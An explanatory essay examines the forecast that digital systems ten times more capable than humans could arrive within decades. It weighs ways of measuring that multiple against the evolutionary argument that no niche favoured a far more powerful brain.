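# Could a digital system ten times more capable than a human, and tireless, exist within decades?

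## What is being claimed, and what would "ten times more capable" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work for which people use their minds, such as proving theorems, writing software or planning. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) trace the question of whether such machines could overtake people to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. In 1965, Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including the design of better machines. A more specific forecast is that digital systems ten times more capable than a human, and able to work without rest, could exist within decades and become common. This forecast is paired with a biological argument that nothing so capable has evolved because, in every way of living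 open to an animal, the drawbacks of a much more powerful brain outweigh the benefits.

A *digital system* is an AI that runs as software on digital computers. Most current ones are built around a *model*, a very large set of numbers. Developers adjust these numbers by running data through the model, which is called *training*. Using the trained model is called *inference*. One running copy is an *instance*, and a single model can have many instances at once. *Capability* means what a system can accomplish on stated tasks under stated conditions, regardless of how it works internally. *Human-level AI*, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. A *superintelligence* is far more capable than people on nearly all of them. A *digital mind* is a digital system with traits such as stable goals, agency and general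 intelligence. It may or may not be conscious, and the forecast concerns only what digital systems can do.

### Four claims in one forecast

The forecast is that such a system is possible, could come within decades, has no equivalent in biology, and could become common. A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the rest.

The essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that the human level of intelligence is not a natural plateau. Evolution happened to reach it under constraints such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal, and a machine has neither. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AIs are counted. That qualification matters because a large organisation of ordinary minds can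 outdo any one person without a single brilliant member. Kevin Kelly (2017), a writer on technology, doubts even this much. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he asks what evidence there is that humans are not the limit of intelligence. This seems a weak argument against the possibility of exceeding that limit, because the same essay grants that calculators and search engines already exceed people along particular dimensions. It is a stronger argument against the idea that one machine could exceed people along all dimensions at once.

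The estimate "within decades" is itself decades old. In *The Age of Robots*, written in 1993, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that emulating a whole brain would take ten trillion arithmetic operations per second, and that computers would have the power to match and exceed even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in under fifty years. His estimate covered only the hardware, which would also need the right software. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge tied the date to when people can build a machine equal to a human. If they can, he saw little doubt that they could build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. Genewein and colleagues write, with many caveats, that AGI may come into reach within perhaps a decade or less. The economics writer Noah Smith hedges much less in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), which holds that people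 have already lost that position or will lose it within a couple of years.

The part about biology starts with Smith's observation that humankind has been the most intelligent thing on the planet for all of recorded history, and for much longer than that. The proposed explanation is that no *niche* would have favoured a brain much more powerful than a human one. A niche is the set of conditions and ways of living in which a species can sustain itself. Chilson and Schwitzgebel lend some support to a related point, that animals' cognitive strengths are often narrow and follow the demands of their niches. But *Plenty of Room Above Us* implies a rival explanation, that slow neurons and narrow birth canals would have hindered the evolution of a better brain even where one would have been an advantage.

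*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) reports that many scientists expect software that emulates human brains closely enough to replace human labour in almost every economic niche, and adds that anyone could copy such software cheaply. Genewein and colleagues extrapolate from recent growth to estimate how common AI systems could become. If the last decade's growth in computing and efficiency continued for another ten years, then for every AI instance that people can run today, they could run more instances than there are humans. This calculation concerns systems like today's, and Genewein and colleagues allow that more advanced ones might need so much more computing that they stay scarce.

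### What could be ten times greater

"Ten times" is the least precise part of the forecast, because capability can increase in different ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. These three kinds of improvement roughly match the forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A *quality superintelligence* thinks at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

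Ten times the speed is the clearest reading. Give a person and a system the same task, hold the quality of the result equal, and compare the clock times. By the standards of this literature a factor of ten is modest. Bostrom's "much faster" meant several powers of ten. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a digital brain could think 10,000 times faster than a human even if it needed a thousand transistor operations in sequence to reproduce the effect of one neural spike. (This is an argument about how fast the parts can switch. It takes for granted that somebody has the program for the brain.)

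Thinking faster also helps less than it seems to when the work involves waiting. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half spent thinking and half on experiments that nobody can hurry. Thinking ten times faster cuts the project to 55 days, which makes it only about 1.8 times faster overall. Kelly calls overlooking this "thinkism". He gives the example of ageing, arguing that no amount of thought about the existing literature will reveal how a cell ages, because somebody has to run the experiments, and their contradictory results call for further experiments.

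"Ten times more capable" could also mean ten times the output per year, which depends on speed, hours worked and the number of copies running. A machine that runs all 8,760 hours of the year works about 4.4 times as long as a person who works 2,000, so it needs only about 2.3 times the person's hourly output to produce ten times as much. On this reading, "ten times more capable, and tireless" counts tirelessness twice, because the tenfold figure already includes it. Ten copies of a system that only matches a person's yearly output would also produce ten times as much, if the work can be divided among them.

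Ten times as many workers often don't produce ten times as much. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would. A commenter under the post claimed more broadly that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so that the total hardly depended on the number of scientists. It would be unwise to rely on the figure, because the commenter had not published the analysis and others in the thread attributed the decline to the easy discoveries having already been made. Still, both sides agree that ten times the researchers need not mean ten times the results.

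One could also compare *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This works well for comparing one system with another but less well for comparing a system with a person, because a task's length is based only on the times of people who finished it.

A tenfold improvement in cost per task is the easiest to reach and the least informative about the system. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about twenty months, even if the system learns to do nothing new.

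That leaves quality of thought, which is probably what most people have in mind when they hear "ten times more capable", but it is the reading for which the number means least. As *Superintelligence 5* points out, it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of intelligence by a number, especially since a system can improve in quality in different ways. People are more capable than chimpanzees at mathematics, but nobody can say whether they are thirty times or thirty thousand times more capable. More data on chimpanzees wouldn't help, because there is no unit for measuring the difference. Extra time doesn't substitute for quality either, since a chimpanzee given ten years to work on a proof still wouldn't produce one.

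### One pair of results, several multiples

Even if everyone agrees on a set of tasks and on what counts as success, the multiple depends on how we calculate it. For example, system A might succeed on 50% of the tasks and system B on 95%.

| Quantity | System A | System B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per 100 tasks | 50 | 95 | 1.9 times as many |
| Failures per 100 tasks | 50 | 5 | a tenth as many |
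| Odds of success | 1 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 19 times as high |
| Chance of ten successes in a row | 0.1% | 60% | about 610 times as high |

(The last row assumes that success on one task makes success on the next neither more nor less likely.)

Every row is correct. Someone who pays for finished work and throws the failures away should care about the 1.9. If each failure takes a day to repair, the relevant number is the one-tenth. For a job with ten steps that must all go right, B is usable and A is close to useless. So two people can look at the same results and disagree about whether B is "ten times better" without either being wrong.

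Success rates also stop at 100%. If people pass half of a test, a perfect system passes only twice as many items. A system can score ten times as high as people only on tests where people score 10% or less. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, has no natural zero, so its scores can show the difference between two systems but not how many times more capable one is, just as 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C.

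### The case against a single scale

The discussion so far concerned one agreed set of tasks. "More capable than a human" is harder to make sense of without specified tasks, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that it has no non-arbitrary meaning. They argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence, which holds that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They note that forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence depend on this model, because without it the vertical axis of the graph doesn't measure anything.

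They take general intelligence to be the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There are enormously many goals and environments, and an entity can be good at some and bad at others. To get a single score, somebody has to sort the tasks into types, weight each type and combine the results, but they argue that no fact about the world determines the weights. A system might score 3.56 under one scheme, "Model X", but there will always be an about equally plausible "Model Y" under which its score is very different.

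The result can depend heavily on how scores are averaged. Suppose a person scores 1 on each of two types of task, while a system scores 20 on one and 0.5 on the other. With equal weights, the system's average is 10.25, so it is "ten times more capable than a human". If its weaker type of task gets nine-tenths of the weight, the average is 2.45. The geometric mean, which many would consider a better way to average ratios, is about 3.2 with equal weights.

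The weights would hardly matter if abilities always rose and fell together, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel spend much of their paper on evidence that they don't. Species differ in which tasks they do well. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, yet nobody infers from this that they have the other abilities that may go with a high IQ in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it is superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, and even within one domain is liable to combine real insight with errors that few humans would make. They conclude that neither one absurd mistake nor one brilliant performance settles whether a system has high general ability. They also expect people to keep outperforming machines at something for as long as the two have different architectures.

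Kelly reached a similar view nine years earlier by comparing animals. He wrote that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent than a person in other respects. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

He added two claims that have held up less well than the first. One was that a general-purpose mind can't match specialised ones, because engineers can't optimise every dimension at once. That may still be true at the extremes, but it was a poor guide to what general systems would be able to do. Smith's list of what AI now does includes winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, getting top marks in graduate classes and doing much of software engineering. The other claim was that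 only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, and that nobody had a measure of output that did the same. The task-length curve that Smith cites, from the evaluation organisation METR, is a candidate for such a measure, though it covers software tasks. Neither objection shows that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and Smith, who is very confident that machines are pulling ahead, concedes that there is no single unarguable measure of it.

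### Averaging over every task

The most ambitious reply is to average over everything. After surveying some seventy definitions of intelligence, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter settled in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), this is among the definitions closest to a consensus. Legg and Hutter then turned it into a formula:

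$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, a world that responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes an agent's score in words as the sum of how well it does in all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 100-bit program about one in $10^{30}$.

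The weights follow a general principle, to prefer simple environments, but they still depend on taste through $K$, so they don't fully answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or in the theory's terms on the reference machine. Switching languages changes that length by at most a constant, which is harmless for many purposes, but in the formula the constant is in an exponent. If the new language adds 20 bits to the description of an environment, the environment keeps only about a millionth of its weight. Hutter, who co-authored the measure, worked through the consequences with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), and they concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

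Requiring everyone to use the same language would not help much. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have programs longer than 100 bits, but the score depends almost completely on those with shorter programs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) adds that the measure is only a theoretical definition and isn't directly suitable for testing real agents. The score also has a maximum, because the rewards are bounded. As with success rates, this means that no agent can score ten times as high as one that already scores above a tenth of the maximum.

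So the objection stands against any claim to have measured intelligence as such, but it does less damage to the forecast, for two reasons. First, an index with chosen weights can still be useful if its makers publish the weights. Economists measure inflation with a chosen basket of goods, even though a different basket would give a different rate. Second, the charge that such an index is anthropocentric, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel make against standard uses of "general intelligence", is much weaker when the claim is explicitly about work that people want done. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad for Legg and Hutter's score could restrict the score to tasks of current and future human interest.

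The second reason is that if a system does at least ten times as well as a person on *every* task in the set, measured in a unit with a true zero such as output per hour, then its weighted average is at least ten times the person's, whatever the weights. The weights matter only where the profile is uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that it always will be, and for current systems they are clearly right. The dispute is then an empirical one about how uneven the profile is over the tasks that somebody cares about.

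### Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the universal measure only as informal background. Their working definitions compare machines with people. They define an AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models are already superhuman in many respects and lack only generality.

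Their bar for superintelligence is far higher. The system must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem, and a system that reliably beats them while taking less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". The experts get only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because otherwise the standard would rise as tools improved. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem. The system may consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

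A system could be ten times more capable than a person on most of the readings above and still fall far short of superintelligence as these authors use the word. Even 10,000 experts working for ten years put in 100,000 expert-years, and a system that needs a tenth of the time does the equivalent in one year. If expert-years added up, which they don't, for the reasons that limit any collective, the system would have to work at 100,000 times the pace of one expert. The same authors acknowledge intermediate systems, such as one that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks. The forecast belongs somewhere in that intermediate range, and evidence for or against full superintelligence bears on it only indirectly.

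### Versions that someone could test

A version of the claim that could turn out false has to name the tasks, the people and the conditions, and it has to use a unit with a true zero. The choice of people matters a good deal. Ten times the median adult at writing software is close to ten times nothing, while ten times a professional programmer is a serious claim. The conditions should cover tools, money, the number of instances and how much human help the system gets. Several readings survive these demands:

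- **Speed.** One instance produces work that judges, who don't know its origin, rate as equal to an expert's, in a tenth of the expert's time. The clock keeps running while the system waits for tools and experiments.
- **Output per year.** On a fixed budget, the system completes ten times as many accepted pieces of work as one full-time expert. Without the fixed budget anyone could buy the multiple by starting more instances.
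- **Reliability.** On tasks where experts sometimes fail, the system fails a tenth as often. This one needs plenty of tasks, since an expert who fails 2% of the time sets a target of two failures in a thousand.
- **Cost.** The system delivers work of the same quality for a tenth of the price, counting what people spend on checking it.

Task length can be added to the list if someone first measures how often people finish the same tasks with the same tools.

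Quality of thought has to be measured by how many experts, working for how long, it takes to match the system on a given problem, rather than as a simple multiple. The DeepMind bar in effect uses this measure, and matching ten experts would be a natural reading of "ten times". The comparison is most informative on problems that don't split into parts. Adding people helps least there, so a system that matches ten of them has probably done something other than work faster. On a problem that no group of people has solved, this comparison is impossible, and the only result to record is whether the system solved it.

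## Why has no animal evolved a far more capable brain?

Natural selection favours a larger brain only if animals that have one leave more surviving offspring than animals with smaller brains. According to the niche argument, a brain much more powerful than a human one would not increase the number of surviving offspring in any niche. If so, the absence of such brains in nature is not evidence that they are impossible.

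What counts is the next small improvement rather than the brain as a whole. Let $B(x)$ be the number of surviving offspring that an animal gains from a brain of size $x$, and $C(x)$ the number that it forgoes by growing, feeding and training that brain. Enlargement stops paying where

$$B'(x)=C'(x),$$

that is, where a little more brain adds as much to the losses as to the gains. The brain may still be worth a great deal at that point. A person without one would leave no children at all, but it doesn't follow that a slightly cleverer person would leave more children than the average. (Size stands in for capability here because fossils preserve skulls. It is a rough stand-in, since whales have larger brains than people.)

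The niche argument has a gap, because showing that the next small increase in brain capability wouldn't benefit a species doesn't show that a far more capable brain wouldn't. Selection works by small steps from a species' current state, while the niche argument is about a brain many steps away. Such a brain might increase an animal's number of offspring once complete, even if every intermediate stage reduced it.

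### Feeding a large brain

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its daily energy. According to *From fossils to mind*, a review of human brain evolution, a child's brain uses more than 60% of the body's resting energy at the age when it forms connections fastest. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, uses a maintenance energy requirement of 313 megajoules a year for each kilogram of brain, compared with 30 for a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. At that rate, a 1.3 kg brain, about the average for a woman, needs about 270 kilocalories a day, or a steady 13 watts. That is easy to supply when food is plentiful, but it matters a good deal in a famine.

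*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that a brain's total energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, and attributes the human brain's 20% share of resting energy use to the large number of neurons that people have. Suppose that a person at rest uses 100 units of energy, 20 in the brain and 80 elsewhere. With ten times as many neurons, each using the same energy as before, the brain would use 200 units and the whole body 280. The person would need nearly three times as much energy at rest, but would be no stronger when gathering the extra food.

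Ten times the capability could require a very different amount of energy from this, because nobody knows how many extra neurons it would take, and the fixed energy use per neuron is an average over whole brains. *From fossils to mind* puts about 80% of human neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, but they use only about 10% of the brain's energy. The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has roughly 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60% of the energy. A cortical neuron therefore uses about 24 times as much energy as a cerebellar one, so the energy a species needs for extra neurons depends heavily on which kind it adds.

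Food also takes time to find. In 2012, Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel argued that primates must trade body size against number of neurons because their feeding hours are limited. They assumed that the calories a primate gathers per hour rise with body mass to the power 0.526. The energy a body needs rises faster, roughly with mass to the power 0.75. The feeding hours required therefore grow with mass to the power 0.224, so an animal ten times as heavy must feed for about 1.7 times as long. Extra neurons add to the feeding time an animal needs.

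*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* challenges the assumption about intake. The exponent of 0.526 came from ten species of non-human primate that live mostly on plants and fruit, whereas early humans probably ate more meat and fat. The paper calculates a day's energy as hours of foraging multiplied by the calories found per hour, and allows the calories per hour to be the same for large and small bodies. Foraging efficiency then matters for sustaining many neurons. This correction seems fair. The length of the day limits an ape that eats leaves, but the limit rises for any animal that finds richer food, so it can't be a fixed limit on brains in general.

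*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* lists three hypotheses about how mammals meet the energy needs of large brains, and says that none of them holds across all groups of mammals. For apes and humans, the evidence seems to favour the maternal energy hypothesis, according to which the energy a mother can supply early in her offspring's life limits the size of its brain.

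A second limit is the narrow birth canal, which restricts brain size at birth. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, attribute its narrowness to walking upright. More of the brain's growth can happen after birth, but the young then take longer to mature, which was far more dangerous for human ancestors than it is for people today.

### The price of a long childhood

A large brain is of little use until the animal has learned something with it, and learning delays breeding. Carl Shulman, who wrote the 2010 paper on brain emulation, calculated the risk of that delay on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. Suppose small mammals or lizards each have a 50% chance of dying every three months or so. If their development takes thirty months instead of three, their number halves about ten times, and 99.9% of them die before they can use what they have learned.

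The host, Dwarkesh Patel, restated the example with monthly deaths, which makes the general rule easier to see. If an animal's chance of dying in each period is $m$, a fraction $(1-m)^n$ of animals survives a delay of $n$ periods. To offset the deaths, each survivor must leave $1/(1-m)^n$ times as many offspring as it would have without the delay.

| Chance of dying | Extra delay | Still alive at the end | Offspring per survivor needed to break even |
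|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a month | 10 months | 0.1% | 1,024 times as many |
| 30% a year | 10 years | 2.8% | 35 times as many |
| 10% a year | 10 years | 35% | 2.9 times as many |
| 2% a year | 10 years | 82% | 1.2 times as many |

(The table leaves out one further cost. In a growing population, animals that breed early also have grandchildren early, so a delay is somewhat worse than these numbers suggest.)

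High death rates almost completely explain why mice don't spend years learning, because no amount of intelligence could make a mouse the thousand times more fertile it would need to be to compensate. The explanation is much weaker for large, long-lived animals. If 2% die each year, a decade of learning makes up for the added risk of dying before breeding if it raises the number of surviving offspring by 22%, which seems achievable with ten years' practice at hunting or finding water. If death rates were the only obstacle, we would expect humans to still be evolving longer childhoods and larger brains.

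Patel asked Shulman why, if intelligence is so powerful, all humans aren't as clever as the cleverest ones. Shulman replied that for most of history the drawbacks and benefits of more cognitive ability were in "pretty close balance". Infectious disease killed a large share of people, and energy that goes to the brain can't go to the immune system. People who needed less food were more likely to survive a famine. Hunting also took the strength to throw a spear hard, as well as a good plan.

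He added that every generation brings new harmful mutations, and that selection removes them fastest where they do most damage to survival and reproduction. If resistance to malaria makes more difference to survival than a slightly better memory, mutations that weaken resistance disappear sooner than those that weaken memory. On this account, human brains fall short even of what the human design allows, because mutations that slightly impair them persist while selection removes more damaging ones.

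Shulman also estimated what a person would gain from a brain twice the size. Brain-scan studies find a correlation of about 0.25 to 0.3 between brain size and cognitive ability, and brain sizes typically vary by around 10%. He treated a doubling as about eight standard deviations of size, which at a correlation of 0.25 predicts a gain of two standard deviations in ability. That would give an average person an IQ of about 130, a level that roughly one person in 44 already reaches, but their body would need a fifth more energy at rest.

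The estimate relies on a weak correlation between brain size and ability among people with ordinary-sized brains, and extrapolates it far beyond anyone who has ever lived. It also assumes that size causes the difference in ability. It could therefore easily be wrong by a large factor in either direction. Still, it makes it plausible that the drawbacks of a larger brain would outweigh the benefits for a hunter-gatherer, and equally plausible that enlarging a brain is an inefficient way to increase capability.

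### What better thinking earns

The drawbacks of a large brain don't fully explain why brains tripled in size in one lineage of primates while most animals kept small ones. Something must have increased the benefits for that lineage. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore coined the phrase "cognitive niche" for a way of living in which people get food by working out how things behave, making tools and sharing what they know. The psychologist Steven Pinker later described it at more length. This way of living lets people invent a new trap within a lifetime, while their prey need many generations to evolve a defence.

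Shulman stresses that the niche reinforces itself. Language and technology let a child learn more useful things per hour, which makes a large brain and a long childhood more valuable. These in turn support more language and technology. Other primates have the beginnings of this. Some use sticks to extract termites, and capuchin monkeys smash clams with rocks, but they don't actively teach these tricks, so their groups keep losing them. Whales have large brains but no hands, so a large brain is useful to them in far fewer ways.

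The rates at which groups gain and lose techniques may explain why the process took off only once. Suppose a group invents one new technique each generation and has a 10% chance of losing each technique it already has. Its stock will settle at around ten, where it typically loses one and gains one per generation. But if more techniques feed more people, and more people invent more techniques, the stock can keep growing. Shulman cites Tasmania as an example of the reverse, because a small, isolated human population there lost some of its fishing techniques.

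Other explanations start with social life. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* describes an analysis by Dunbar and Shultz in which predators drive primates into larger groups, larger groups require better social skills, and those skills require a larger neocortex, the main part of the cerebral cortex. The larger brain then needs more food, which leads to better foraging. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) doubt that correlations like the one between brain size and group size can establish the cause. Large groups may have favoured larger brains, or brains that grew for some other reason may have made large groups possible.

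González-Forero and Gardner (2018) prefer to simulate brain evolution and see which conditions lead to a human brain. In their model, described in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, females divide their energy among the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Some of the brain's share goes into learning and remembering skills. The females use these skills to get food, which provides energy for further growth. They face four kinds of challenge: getting food alone, getting it with a partner, outwitting another individual, and teaming up to outwit another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the mix of challenges and looked for the one that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies.

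The best fit was 60% solitary challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. Competition between individuals could start an arms race in brain size, but given how much energy brains use, the race never ended in a stable brain and body of human size. Cooperation made brains smaller. *How human brains became so big* (2018), a news report on the work, explains that individuals who can rely on each other's resources save energy by growing smaller brains.

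Hard problems weren't enough to produce human-sized brains. The benefits of learning also had to keep growing at high levels of skill instead of levelling off early. González-Forero suggests that culture had this effect, because a skilled person surrounded by accumulated knowledge still has more to learn. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents separate models in which culture drives the evolution of larger brains. The energy model doesn't simulate culture, but it includes a curve relating skill to food, and culture is one possible reason for the curve's shape.

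The niche argument depends more on the top of that curve than on its shape. Skill raises an animal's efficiency at extracting energy, which runs from 0 to 1. An animal already close to 1 gains almost nothing from any improvement in its thinking, so the model has a built-in limit on how useful intelligence can be. That may be reasonable for foraging, but it means the model can't provide independent evidence for a ceiling. The percentages also call for caution, because González-Forero and Gardner found them by searching for the values that best matched the observed brain and body sizes, and there is little evidence of how prehistoric people divided their time.

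### A brain that grew as a by-product

González-Forero's 2024 paper puts the same model into a framework that follows evolution step by step, where earlier versions had only calculated the end point. Simulated brains more than doubled from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg, and changes in the mix of challenges, the returns from learning and the way partners' skills combine were enough to produce adults like those of seven extinct and living human relatives and ancestors, ourselves included. The surprise was that selection never acted directly on brain size. In slightly simplified notation, the average brain size $\bar{x}_b$ at a given age changes over evolutionary time $\tau$ as

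$$\frac{d\bar{x}_b}{d\tau}=\iota\sum_j L_{b,j}\,\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial x_{r,j}}.$$

Here $x_{r,j}$ is the amount of mature egg-producing tissue at age $j$, which determines fertility, and the last term is the strength of selection on it. $L_{b,j}$ measures how much inherited changes in brain size go together with changes in that tissue, and $\iota$ measures the supply of mutations. If every $L_{b,j}$ is zero, brain size doesn't evolve. In the simulated human lineage, larger brains went together with greater fertility late in life, so selection for late fertility also enlarged the brain. A likely reason is that a girl whose body puts more energy into growing her brain can find more food as a woman.

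I don't think this result does much damage to the niche argument, which assumes that selection acts directly on the brain, because the result follows partly from how the model is set up. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on the reproductive tissue, so a female's intelligence can't help her escape a predator. González-Forero also reports that the energy the brain needs never directly reduced the number of offspring, but often did reduce it once effects on development were included. An earlier study concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven the increase, but it assumed that other traits under selection didn't matter. González-Forero's model rules out direct selection on brain size by assumption, so the disagreement is still open.

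González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the simulated histories with fossils in 2025, and the match was uneven. The simulated path to modern humans looks about right and includes the recent slight fall in brain size, but the fall comes much too early. Simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size far sooner than the fossils indicate. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis*, an early human relative, swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling. The researchers describe the comparison as a first illustration, and no one has yet systematically compared rival models.

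### A ceiling, or the first species past a threshold?

The niche argument explains well why mice stay small-brained and why people weren't under strong pressure to become cleverer. But its conclusion covers every niche, and another explanation fits the absence of smarter animals equally well. If the benefits of intelligence jump once a species can accumulate knowledge, the first species to reach that threshold would spread quickly and soon begin to study its own brain. It would find no smarter animals, however useful a more capable brain might have been.

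Even a beneficial mutation can take a long time to spread. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 23 years a generation, that is more than 200,000 years. Farming began roughly 10,000 years ago, or about 435 generations, in which the same mutation would spread only from 0.01% to 0.015%. So the fact that people haven't evolved better brains since then is very weak evidence that such brains wouldn't raise their fitness.

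Strong selection can spread a trait quickly. The ability to digest milk as an adult spread over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, and about 35% of adults now have it. If greater intelligence had given as large a reproductive advantage, it might have left a similar genetic trace. The apparent absence of one supports Shulman's view that the benefits and drawbacks of greater intelligence were closely balanced, though a trait that depends on very many genes would probably leave a fainter trace than one that depends on a few.

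Brains have grown larger in some lineages, but not steadily or in all of them. The brains of human ancestors tripled in size in about four million years, and Muthukrishna and colleagues mention comparisons suggesting that this was part of a broader trend towards larger, more complex brains in many groups of animals. However, *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* reports that the brains of placental mammals at first shrank relative to their bodies, because bodies grew faster. Two late human relatives, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, had less than half the brain mass of modern people. Small brains evidently remained workable even for close relatives of ours, as the niche argument would predict.

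Fossils show that a primate brain larger than ours can work, so something else must have stopped human brains from growing. Some later Neanderthals had brains of 1,600 to 1,700 cubic centimetres, about a fifth to a quarter larger than today's human average of 1,350. Human brains also appear to have shrunk within the last 10,000 years, a period in which people learned to write and to smelt metal, so by then populations could accomplish more without larger brains.

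González-Forero's simulations suggest another reason why growth might stop. In the model, more fertility would always be better, so the fitness landscape has no peak. Evolution stops because development no longer supplies inherited variation in the favoured direction, much as a walker who must keep to a footpath stops at its highest point even if the hill continues upwards. If real brains stopped growing for this reason, their size reflects the path evolution took and is weak evidence about the value of a better brain off that path.

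James Miles, who writes on the implications of evolutionary theory, argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024) that intelligence has two ceilings. He claims that group life sets the first, for animals without language. Cleverer primates are better at cheating, and smaller groups leave less room for it, so cleverness conflicts with large-scale cooperation. In his account, humans passed this ceiling through a rare transition to language and culture. After that, shared concepts rather than genes held groups together, natural selection had nothing left to act on, and intelligence stopped rising. He concludes that any intelligent species anywhere will average about the human level.

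Miles's lower ceiling is hard to reconcile with Dunbar and Shultz's analysis, in which larger groups go with larger neocortices. The upper ceiling has a more basic problem because culture changes which traits selection favours but doesn't stop selection. Adult milk digestion spread because people had taken up dairying. Culture could weaken selection for intelligence, for instance by letting people copy solutions they couldn't have found themselves. It could also strengthen it by giving quick learners more to learn, as happens in the models where culture enlarges brains. Miles's argument requires these effects to cancel out in every species that develops culture, from the moment it does so, and his essay doesn't establish that they would.

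Even if Miles were right, his ceiling would apply only to minds that evolve naturally. He treats artificial general intelligence as possible and worries that it might lack human compassion.

### Which constraints engineers escape

Bostrom and Sandberg use the same puzzle as the niche argument to judge proposals for enhancing people. If a change would be an improvement, why haven't people already evolved it? They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and they accept three kinds of answer: circumstances may have changed so that an old disadvantage has shrunk, people may want something other than offspring, or evolution may have had no way to produce the change. All three also apply to machines.

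Most of the costs of a large brain have changed beyond recognition. A digital system doesn't forage, and a data centre doesn't have to pass through a pelvis. The cost of delay changes most. Shulman points out that the cost of a longer training run rises almost linearly with the computing involved, so ten times as much training costs about ten times as much, where the small mammal in his example paid a factor of 1,024. He infers that animals are badly undertrained. By a rule that AI developers use to balance the size of a model against the amount of training data, a brain of human size would merit many millions of years of education. (He also grants that brains learned more efficiently than the models of 2023, so they need less training to reach a given standard.)

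Evolution and AI developers differ just as much in what they select for. A gene for mathematical talent spreads only if people who carry it have more surviving children. A developer who wants a system that proves theorems can reward it for proving theorems, and doesn't have to spend any of the budget on muscles or an immune system.

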